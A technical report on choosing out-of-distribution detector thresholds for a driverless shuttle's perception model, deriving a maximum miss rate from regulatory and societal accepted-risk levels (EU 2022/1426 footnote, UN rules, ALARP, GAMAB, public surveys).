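# Choosing out-of-distribution detection thresholds from societally accepted risk levels

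## What an out-of-distribution detector decides and what its threshold does

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising when an input to a machine-learning system is unlike the system's training data. A detector gives each input a novelty score and raises an alarm when the score passes a fixed threshold. An alarm usually triggers a fallback, in which the system stops, hands over to a person or declines to answer. The threshold therefore determines how often the system acts on inputs that its training did not cover and how often it stops work unnecessarily. Researchers mostly set the threshold by a convention of their field. A regulator would want a threshold that keeps the whole system's harm within a level that people accept, and deriving one begins with what a detector measures.

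### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier trained on ten kinds of object can give only ten answers. Given a picture of something else, it still divides its probability among those ten, and ordinary training does not make it divide the probability evenly. The probability of the top answer is called the classifier's confidence. *DSDE* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles that labelled pictures of street numbers as dogs, birds and airplanes with almost 100% confidence. Another classifier, trained on handwritten digits, classified a photograph of a dog as a 7 with at least 98% confidence.

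*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that classifiers built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, must be highly confident on some inputs far from their training data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the output for every class is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Almost any input, multiplied by a larger and larger factor, eventually stays in one region, where each class's output changes at a constant rate. The gap between the leading class and the rest therefore grows without limit. The classifier's final step (the softmax) turns outputs into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, so the leading class's probability tends to 1. The proof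 requires that no two classes have identical weights in that region, a condition that a normally trained network will hardly ever violate.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values are bounded. The evidence for images is experimental. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class stops confidence from rising arbitrarily high far from the training data. This remedy is partial, because a network can still assign very high confidence to a novel image that lies close to its training data.

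A detector assesses whether a model's output deserves trust, but it is of little use alone. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that adding a detector changes the design of the whole system, since something has to receive the alarm and act on it, such as a human operator or a safe fallback mechanism.

The running example is a driverless shuttle whose camera sends 10 frames a second to a learned perception model. A detector scores every frame, and the shuttle stops if the detector raises an alarm. The shuttle's figures are assumed for illustration, except for its risk target, which comes from an EU regulation.

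### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the novelty score. Some use the classifier's confidence, giving a higher score when the top answer has a lower probability. Others use distance in feature space, which is how far the network's internal values for an input are from those for the training data. Others use reconstruction error. In these detectors, a second network learns to compress and rebuild ordinary inputs, and the score is the size of its error when rebuilding the new input.

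Confidence scores have the weakness just described, and reconstruction has its own. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for detectors that monitor systems trained by trial and error, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) observe that a flexible network can reconstruct some novel inputs too well. They also warn against reading the reconstruction error as a calibrated probability. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the input is novel, so choosing a sensible threshold requires data on how scores are distributed for ordinary and novel inputs.

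Once there is a threshold, four things can happen.

| | Score at or below the threshold: no alarm | Score above the threshold: alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary input** | Correct acceptance: the shuttle drives on | False alarm: the shuttle stops for nothing |
| **Novel input** | Miss: the shuttle drives on with perception it should not trust | Detection: the shuttle stops |

The false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that trigger an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of novel inputs that do not. Each rate is calculated over only one kind of input, so neither depends on how common novel inputs are. Misses can allow hazardous operation. False alarms cause needless shutdowns. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that they can also lead operators to ignore alerts, which makes false alarms a safety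 problem too.

If every novel input scored higher than every ordinary one, a threshold between the two groups would avoid both errors. In practice the groups usually overlap. Suppose that the scores of ordinary frames form a bell curve centred on 30 with a standard deviation of 10, and that those of novel frames form a wider one centred on 55 with a standard deviation of 15. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is exact up to rounding:

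| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30.3 | 49% | 5% |
| 40 | 16% | 16% |
| 46.4 | 5% | 28% |
| 53.3 | 1% | 45% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms on ordinary frames but makes the detector miss more novel ones. Each threshold produces a pair of error rates, called an operating point. Lowering both rates at once requires a better detector, one whose scores for ordinary and novel frames overlap less.

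The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (one minus the miss rate) against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUROC, summarizes it in one number. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes the AUROC as the probability that a randomly drawn novel input scores higher than a randomly drawn ordinary one, with ties counting one half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The invented detector above has an AUROC of about 0.92, but because this figure covers all thresholds, it gives no reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

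### Opposite meanings of "false positive rate"

Before using an error rate from the literature, readers need to know which class the paper treats as positive. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ordinary inputs as positive, others treat novel inputs as positive, and some don't specify which. A false positive is a false alarm if novel inputs are positive, but a miss (a novel input that the detector accepted) if ordinary inputs are positive.

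The confusion is worst in a very common metric, FPR@95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) uses it to mean the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) uses it to mean the share of novel inputs accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary ones. For the same scores from the invented detector, FPR@95 is 49% under the first definition and 28% under the second.

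Even successive versions of one benchmark differ on which inputs count as positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used test suite for image classifiers, treated ordinary inputs as positive, while its successor treated novel ones as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a suite for medical images, calls novel inputs positive but measures its false positive rate with 95% of ordinary data correctly classified. By that definition the rate would always be 5%, so the reported figure is presumably the share of novel inputs that the detector misses. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, even links accepting novel inputs to a "propensity for false alarms". The direction of the score also varies. Geng and colleagues use a high score to mean that an input is familiar, and raise the alarm when the score is low.

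AUROC stays the same when the positive and negative labels are swapped, provided the score's direction is reversed too. Other metrics can change, so the rest of this report avoids the term "positive". A false alarm is an alarm on an ordinary input, a miss is a novel input that raises no alarm, and a higher score means a more novel input.

### Where the 95% comes from

The usual research threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. Geng and colleagues show how to set it by scoring a set of ordinary inputs, sorting the scores, and placing the threshold so that the 5% that look most novel fall on the alarm side. This requires no novel data. It also gives every method the same false-alarm rate, which makes their miss rates comparable and is a good reason to agree on a rate when ranking methods on a benchmark.

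The 95% convention does not justify using that number to set a vehicle's threshold. It ignores what happens after an alarm or a miss, and the same 95% is used for images of skin lesions and street scenes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list papers that fix the rate at 80% instead. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, calls the 95% point "one arbitrary threshold". On the shuttle, a false-alarm rate of 5% at 10 frames a second means one false alarm every two seconds on average. The alarms would cluster because successive frames are similar, but the shuttle would still make little progress. The same rate could be acceptable in a program that sorts holiday photographs.

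Some papers report both kinds of error. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) gives the false-alarm rate at 95% detection and the miss rate at 95% acceptance, and describes these operating points as relevant to deployment. The two rates together are more informative than either alone, though both 95% levels are still set by convention.

### One threshold for every kind of novelty

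Humblot-Renaux and colleagues made the more basic criticism that benchmarks typically pair one ordinary dataset with several novel ones and treat each pair as a separate problem. AUROC sweeps over all thresholds for each pair, and even a metric with a fixed detection rate may use a different threshold for each novel dataset. A deployed system has to use one threshold for all inputs, and no one knows in advance which dataset the next input will resemble.

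In their experiment, the share of out-of-distribution images that a detector missed at a fixed threshold depended heavily on where the images came from. They applied ODIN, a detector based on classifier confidence, to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and fixed a single threshold that gave 5% false alarms. ODIN missed 4.3% of the images from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, 11.4% of those from LSUN, a collection of scenes, and 50.9% of the street numbers in SVHN, even though its AUROC on the street numbers was a respectable-looking 89.9%. A threshold chosen to make the false-alarm and miss rates equal on the street numbers would have brought both to 18.5%, but choosing it requires knowing in advance that street numbers will appear. A second detector, SNGP, did worst on Tiny ImageNet, missing 14.1% of its images at the same false-alarm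 rate and about 5% of each of the other two sets.

The miss rate at 5% false alarms therefore depends on the kind of novelty, and the ranking of two detectors can flip with it. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone who sets a threshold, and it matters more than the metric the paper proposes, the area under the threshold curve. That metric averages the two error rates over all thresholds, giving misses and false alarms equal weight, and rewards detectors that score ordinary and novel inputs far apart. Because it is also a summary over thresholds, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting error rates at a fixed threshold beside it. That threshold should be set using ordinary data or a separate novel dataset that is not used in the final test.

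The complaint that the threshold changes with the novel dataset applies to some metrics more than others. A threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs depends only on ordinary data, so it stays the same for every novel dataset. A threshold set to catch a fixed share of novel inputs does change.

Benchmarks have changed only partly since 2023. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sorts novel datasets into near and far groups and averages the AUROC within each. It sets aside separate novel images for tuning, which is better than tuning on test data, but it tunes for the best AUROC and does not fix a threshold. Because it counts novel inputs as positive, its FPR@95 by definition requires a new threshold for each dataset. *OpenMIBOOD* also keeps AUROC as its main metric. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which proposes a new detector,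 still reports AUROC and FPR@95 separately for each dataset.

Mittag and colleagues inject nine kinds of fault into a simulated lunar lander and compute the false-alarm rate at 95% detection separately for each, but they set the alarm threshold using fault-free flights. Detection performance varies widely by fault. The best detector for sensor noise reaches an AUROC of 0.999, while the best detector for a fault that alters the craft's motion when the main engine fires reaches only 0.636. Choosing a detector by its benchmark rank is risky because *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that the best one changes with the domain of the ordinary data.

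The closest thing to a deployment test comes from industrial inspection. In a challenge built on MVTec AD 2, a set of product images with defects, the main metric compares a yes-or-no map of defective pixels with the true map, so entrants must choose a threshold, as *RoBiS* (2025) explains. According to *SuperADD* (2026), the organisers keep the labels of the private test images on a server, and some of those images have lighting that the training data lacked. Entrants therefore set their thresholds without seeing those labels. That metric, F1, weighs missed defects against false detections by the same formula for every product, however serious a missed defect would be.

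### From an accepted risk to a threshold

Hodge and colleagues ask developers to specify a detector's required performance as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, rather than asking for robustness in general. They leave X and Y open. To set them, a developer first finds the frequency of harm that a regulator or the public accepts, then defines which novel inputs count and how to count them, and from these derives a maximum miss rate. A limit on needless stops gives the maximum false-alarm rate. Together, the two limits determine the range of acceptable thresholds, though it's possible that no threshold meets both. The developer calibrates the threshold on held-out ordinary data, then estimates the miss rate by testing on novel inputs. This estimate is the least certain number in the process, because the inputs that matter most may be of kinds that nobody has collected.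 Finally, the developer checks the whole system against the accepted risk and, once the shuttle is in service, keeps the threshold valid as conditions change.

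## Finding the level of risk that regulators or the public accept

Few laws state an accepted risk level as a frequency of harm. Most require risk to be acceptable, or not unreasonable, and leave the manufacturer to decide what frequency that means. A footnote in an EU regulation on driverless vehicles comes closest to giving the shuttle's developer a figure.

### The footnote in the EU regulation

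*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval, the permission to sell a vehicle model across the EU, for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. It covers driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, which includes the shuttle. It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must define the acceptance criteria, which are the accepted risk level written as testable requirements. When setting them, it must take into account accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art, where available.

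As an example, a footnote to Annex II says that a manufacturer could consider 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation when it first brings such a vehicle to market, a figure based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. That is one death in 10 million hours, or 2,500 years of operation for a single shuttle running 4,000 hours a year. The footnote also allows other metrics and methods, provided the manufacturer can show that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The figure is therefore a suggestion, and a manufacturer that meets it still has to satisfy the rest of the regulation.

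The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) revised several of the 2022 regulation's definitions and added requirements for automated parking, but it left Annex II, including the footnote, unchanged. According to the 2026 regulation, driverless vehicles have so far entered the EU market under a small-series scheme, which limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year. The regulation begins to lift that limit, but only for automated parking. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would operate for 6 million hours a year. At 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour, it would cause 0.6 deaths a year on average, or one every 20 months.

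### From accident records to a target

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, published voluntary guidance on how to use the footnote. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval*, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) call the figure "merely one example" and recommend deriving a more suitable one for each use where the data allow it.

The derivation starts with a human-driven service that resembles the new one. The guidance pairs shuttles with buses, robotaxis with taxis, and hub-to-hub freight with trucks. The manufacturer then estimates how risky that service is today in similar operating conditions, including the country where relevant. It may count fatalities, injuries or collisions, possibly per hour, kilometre or trip, or it may measure the energy of impacts. Finally, it combines the automated vehicle's remaining risk across all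 scenarios and compares the total with the reference value.

There are often too few data to estimate the death rate precisely. In an invented example, buses on comparable city routes across a country ran for 200 million hours, and 30 people died in crashes involving them. The rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The 95% confidence interval for a count of 30 runs from about 20 to 43 deaths, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 1.0 and 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. If the manufacturer restricts the comparison to the one city where the shuttle will run, and finds 3 deaths in 20 million hours, the estimated rate is the same. But the interval now runs from 0.3 to 4.4 × 10⁻⁷, so its upper end is about 14 times its lower end. Data that match the shuttle's operating conditions more closely are more relevant, but they include fewer deaths, so the estimate is less precise. Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that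 sufficiently detailed data may not exist yet, and allow expert judgement to fill the gap.

The choice of unit also matters. A rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 6.7 deaths per billion kilometres at an average speed of 15 km/h, but only 2 at 50 km/h. A per-hour target therefore lets a slow shuttle cause more than three times as many deaths per kilometre as a faster bus. Both units are valid, so a manufacturer could choose whichever makes its vehicle look safer.

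The guidance lists further flaws in accident data. Records use different definitions and vary in how many accidents they miss. An EU-wide average ignores differences between vehicle types and operating conditions, and it mixes competent and careful drivers with the rest. People involved in fatal crashes are especially unrepresentative of careful drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that manufacturers compensate with a more ambitious target. They add that manufacturers may take into account that society is particularly unwilling to accept crashes involving automated vehicles, and that raising the standard over time may be good practice, though they do not say by how much.

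### A careful driver as the standard

The newest international rules have no such footnote. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards voted for the first global regulations on fully automated driving. The Korea Herald reported that identical rules went into two treaties. According to Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), UN Regulation No. 185 will bind countries that approve vehicles before sale, including those in the EU, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 gives countries such as the United States, Canada and China a standard they may write into their own laws.

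Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the contracting parties six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than one-fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead put the start about a month after the vote.

Both sets of rules require a manufacturer to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Mondaq reports that they set no fixed performance metrics. According to a session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in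 stated conditions.

This standard is harder to convert into a frequency than the EU's comparison with existing services. Buses have an accident record, but nobody keeps a separate one for competent and careful drivers, because the description refers to an ideal that the same person may meet at one time and not at another. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal for explaining the requirement, would have each manufacturer state how it interprets the concept and would accept at least two approaches. One compares the system with a model of a reference driver, and the other examines whether the system behaves like a careful driver. Draft wording in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that no single approach is presumed better.

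Carmakers and consumer advocates usually disagree, but the vagueness bothers both. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) told the US road-safety regulator that it was concerned about the requirement and wanted terms that someone can assess and verify. Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the same draft, wanted regulators to evaluate the system as a driver and hold it to demonstrable, enforceable standards. Regulators have little reason to do without a number. One objection is that a fixed number would suit some vehicles and roads badly and would soon be out of date, but regulators could revise it.

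British law uses a similar standard. When the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales consulted on automated vehicles, they offered three possible standards: safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful driver, and as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident. Some respondents thought all three were too low. The standard in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is that automated vehicles be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that road safety improve overall. In June 2026 the UK government (2026) was consulting on the safety principles that will specify what this standard requires.

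The maximum miss rate for the shuttle's detector has to come from a frequency of harm, which a description of good driving does not provide. A manufacturer working under the UN rules must therefore choose a frequency itself and defend it in the safety case.

### Aviation, medicine and the AI Act

Aviation has the best-known numerical targets. European and American guidance for large aeroplanes classifies failure conditions by their effects and sets a maximum probability per flight hour for each class. The limit is 10⁻⁵ for a major condition, which significantly reduces safety margins or burdens the crew, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one, which may kill a small number of occupants, and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one, which would normally destroy the aircraft.

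The last figure came from accident records. Aeroplanes had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together. They assumed that an aeroplane has about 100 possible failures of this kind, a number the guidance describes as arbitrary, and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

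Aviation's 10⁻⁹ limit applies to one failure condition, while the road figure of 10⁻⁷ counts deaths from all causes, so comparing them does not show that aeroplanes are a hundred times safer. The aviation total for system failures is also 10⁻⁷ per hour, though it counts lost aircraft, each of which may carry hundreds of people.

Medical-device law has no comparable table. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing these risks, requires each manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the level. Weighing benefit against risk is easier to defend for medical devices because the patient usually receives both, whereas a pedestrian near the shuttle bears some of its risk and may never ride in it.

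Article 9 of the EU AI Act follows the medical model. Providers of high-risk AI systems must reduce risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand. A detector's miss rate fits that description well, but the Act sets no value for it. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Article 9 largely does not cover road vehicles, because the Act leaves them to vehicle-approval law and only obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when writing new vehicle rules.

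### Four rules for choosing a number

Where the law gives no figure, safety engineers use one of several general rules to derive one.

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable" and comes from British law. In a 1949 case about a mining death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The UK's Health and Safety Executive later added an upper and a lower limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as intolerable in normal circumstances, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator has to keep reducing risk until the cost of the next precaution would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

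Suppose an extra sensor would halve the shuttle's rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Over ten years at 4,000 hours a year, it would prevent 0.002 deaths per vehicle. If the regulator values preventing a death at €3 million, the benefit is €6,000. If it treats a cost of more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate, the manufacturer has to fit the sensor at any price up to €18,000. The €3 million and the factor of three are both assumptions, and ALARP gives no target until someone has chosen them.

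GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new railway or other guided transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk makes the same kind of comparison. GAMAB needs only accident data for the existing system, but it sets a lenient target if that system is unsafe, as it would for shuttles in a country with dangerous buses.

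Minimum endogenous mortality, a method described in the European railway standard EN 50126, bases its risk limit on natural death rates rather than on transport risk. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, that of children between 5 and 15, for which the standard's figure is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per year. A new technical system should not raise that rate by more than 5%, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. The 5% assumes that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems at once. Child mortality in rich countries has since fallen below the standard's figure, so a calculation with current data would give a lower limit.

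A positive risk balance requires automated driving to cause less harm than human driving. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving adopted it in 2017 as a condition for licensing and accepted that some technically unavoidable risk would remain. The rule is stricter than GAMAB, which permits equal risk, but it does not specify how much less harm automated driving must cause.

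### One set of accident data, five targets

The rules produce very different results for the same data. About 20,400 people died on EU roads in 2023, in a population of about 449 million, which is a yearly risk of 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ per person. Suppose that automated vehicles replaced all road traffic and total driving hours stayed the same. For the last column, suppose also that today's rate is exactly the footnote's 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, although that figure is only indicative.

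| Rule | Yearly risk of death per person | Relative to today | Deaths per hour of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP, upper limit for the public | 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 times | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| GAMAB | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | the same | 10⁻⁷ |
| Positive risk balance | below 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | lower | below 10⁻⁷ |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | 10⁻⁵ | 0.22 times | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ALARP, broadly acceptable level | 10⁻⁶ | 0.022 times | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

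Minimum endogenous mortality allows less than a quarter of the deaths that GAMAB does. The death rate on today's roads exceeds that limit but is well below the upper limit for ALARP. The two ALARP rows differ by a factor of 100 because they mark the ends of a range, and where a particular vehicle belongs in that range depends on the cost of precautions.

The order of the rows can also change, because minimum endogenous mortality limits the risk to one person from one system. Take a commuter who spends 150 hours a year on a shuttle that just meets a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If half of those deaths were passengers and the shuttle carried eight people on average, the commuter's risk would be about 10⁻⁶ a year, a tenth of what the rule allows. A manufacturer of one shuttle line could satisfy the rule easily, while a country that converted all its traffic to the same standard would break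 it. Anyone who quotes such a target needs to state whether it limits the risk to an individual or the number of deaths in society.

### Objections to a single net figure

All these targets total the harm across everyone. Koopman (2023), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the US Congress that the usual comparator, the average American road death rate, includes drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts, and old cars without modern safety features. About a third of US road deaths occur in crashes involving a drunk driver, so a self-driving car that only matches the average is much more dangerous than a sober person in a new car. It would count as safe under GAMAB but would probably fail the UN's standard.

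Koopman and the law professor William Widen have since argued that no net figure is enough, even with a better comparator. One concern is that risk can shift from one group to another while the total falls. Suppose buses on a route kill 10 people per 100 million hours, 6 of them pedestrians or cyclists, and shuttles would kill 8, all of them pedestrians or cyclists. Replacing the buses with shuttles would reduce total deaths by 20% and benefit passengers, who chose to ride, but it would raise the risk to people outside the vehicle by a third.

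Koopman and Widen also object that a good average safety record can hide negligent driving. A court would not excuse a driver for running a red light and killing someone just because he usually drives better than most people. Similarly, a shuttle's average record is a poor excuse for harming someone through a perception failure that any attentive person would have avoided.

A defender of the net figure can reply that these are reasons to add requirements, and that the total still matters because it is a count of lives. The EU regulation already combines the total with such requirements. It forbids manufacturers to put the protection of people inside the vehicle above that of people outside, and it requires compliance with traffic rules. It also prescribes behaviour in particular scenarios, whatever the overall death rate. For example, when another vehicle cuts in front of a shuttle that has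 standing passengers and is travelling 30 km/h faster, the shuttle must avoid a collision if at least 1.9 seconds remain before impact and the other vehicle was visible for long enough beforehand. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* goes further and proposes 12 criteria for deciding whether a system is ready for the road, including predicted collision risk and interactions with vulnerable road users.

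Separate limits protect groups that an overall limit would not, but each must be based on fewer accidents. In the invented city with 3 deaths, a target for cyclists might be based on one death or none. Limits on injuries or collisions can help because these are more common, though a detector that prevents minor collisions may not prevent the rare fatal ones. The sensible course for the shuttle is to keep the overall target and also require that it pose no more risk to pedestrians and cyclists than the buses it replaces. This requirement is important because the detector will miss some unfamiliar objects, and an unfamiliar object on the road is quite likely to be a person with unusual clothing, equipment or movements.

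A stricter position is that a whole fleet should cause no deaths. Aviation guidance comes close to this, since it calls a catastrophic failure "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it during the life of all aeroplanes of one type. A fleet of 1,500 shuttles would run for 60 million hours in ten years. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it would cause six deaths on average. To have a 95% chance of causing none, it would need a rate of about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 100 times lower.

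Such a target is attractive because the public reacts to individual crashes and does not see rates. But the permitted rate falls as the fleet grows, so a vehicle that was safe enough in a small trial would become unacceptable if many cities bought it. The target also leaves out the comparison with human drivers. If buses killed at the footnote's rate, 1,500 of them would also cause six deaths in those ten years, and banning a shuttle expected to cause one death would lead to five more deaths.

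### What people accept and what they say they want

Regulators often justify a target by claiming that the public already accepts a similar risk. The two ways to check this claim give conflicting results.

Chauncey Starr proposed the first in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). He assumed that society learns to balance risk and benefit acceptably by trial and error, so accident statistics show what people accept. He compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with their estimated benefits, and concluded that the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. Taken literally, the result supports a much lower limit for a pedestrian than for a passenger, which is another argument against a single total.

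Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how risky each ought to be (*How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, 1978). The participants generally found current risks too high. They were willing to accept higher risks from more beneficial activities, but the current risks they perceived bore little relation to the benefits. If they were representative, Starr's statistics show what people put up with, not what they consider acceptable. A small group of civic volunteers in the 1970s is weak evidence about the public at large, but the objection to Starr does not depend on the sample, because someone who drives for lack of a bus has not thereby approved the death rate on the road.

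In surveys, people want automated vehicles to be much safer than human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu, in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), asked 499 people whether they would accept various frequencies of traffic deaths. Some respondents judged human-driven vehicles and others self-driving ones. The researchers compared the frequencies that the two groups found equally acceptable, and estimated that people would tolerate self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents wanted a risk two orders of magnitude below today's.

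A fourfold to fivefold improvement on the footnote's figure gives 2 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, and a hundredfold improvement gives 10⁻⁹. The first range happens to include the value from minimum endogenous mortality, although the two methods are unrelated.

These answers may partly reflect errors of judgement. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2021), which reports three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan attribute the extreme demands to distrust of algorithms and to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who wrongly thinks he is safer than 80% of drivers will see no benefit in a car that is safer than 60% of them. A regulator could reasonably decline to base the law on that mistake.

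Strict safety requirements can also lead to more deaths by delaying the introduction of safer cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled US road deaths under different policies. In nearly all the futures they considered, allowing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver saved more lives than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They assumed that the vehicles improve with experience on the road and that the public keeps using them after early crashes. If a few deaths led governments to ban the technology, waiting could turn out better. A survey cannot establish which policy is better, but it gives some warning of how the public would react to early crashes.

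Accident statistics are a better starting point for the shuttle than surveys, because they describe real harm and anyone can check them. But a regulator can't simply adopt the number from either method, and the surveys are a good reason to set the accepted risk below the accident rate.

### Whether a tolerated risk is justified

Even if surveys and statistics agreed perfectly on what risk people tolerate, it would still be unclear whether a manufacturer may impose that risk. People once tolerated cars without seat belts, for example. The Health and Safety Executive distinguishes tolerating a risk from regarding it as negligible. Tolerating a risk means living with it to secure a benefit while someone keeps it under control. On this view, toleration lasts only as long as the risk brings that benefit and someone keeps working to reduce it.

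*Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff et al., 1981) argues that people accept options, each with its own risk, benefits and drawbacks, rather than risks in isolation. A death rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour may be acceptable if the alternative is an ageing bus, and unacceptable if a slightly slower shuttle would halve the rate at no cost. This is a strong argument against copying a target from one product to another. It also explains why the EU regulation requires manufacturers to consider the state of the art as well as past accidents.

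The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a more demanding condition in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. A shuttle service could meet this condition even for pedestrians who never ride it, since they may benefit from safer streets and they expose others to risk when they drive. It fails the condition if the shuttles run mainly through one neighbourhood and serve another. A strict reading might rule out much ordinary traffic, but the condition takes into account who bears the risk and who gains, which a death rate cannot show.

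It therefore matters who chooses the number. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer proposes and justifies the acceptance criteria, and the approval authority decides whether the evidence is satisfactory. The manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the system's life. This arrangement has practical merit because the manufacturer knows the vehicle best and the authority may have no better accident data. But the manufacturer profits from a lenient target, and pedestrians take no part in the decision. An elected body that publishes a target after consultation has a better claim to represent them, even if it relies on the manufacturer's engineers for the calculations. The EU footnote is a compromise between the two approaches. The Commission published a figure after national experts on its technical committee had approved the regulation, but left manufacturers free to depart from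 it.

### What to write down

A risk figure such as 10⁻⁷ means little without the terms that define it. The shuttle's developer should record those terms before working on the detector, because each can change the target by a large factor and it is tempting to adjust them after seeing test results.

| Term | Shuttle's entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | Death of any person, within 30 days, from a crash involving the shuttle |
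| Unit of exposure | One hour of operation with the automated system driving |
| Population | Passengers and all other road users, with a separate check for pedestrians and cyclists |
| Comparator | Human-driven buses in comparable service |
| Accepted risk level | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, for the whole vehicle |
| Who decided | The manufacturer adopted the EU footnote's figure; the approval authority reviews it |

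The 30-day period follows the usual European definition of a road death, and a shorter period would make the shuttle look safer. The definition of harm includes crashes that another driver caused, because the accident statistics used for the comparator include them. The record should also contain the reasons for each entry and a review date, since the buses and the technology will improve.

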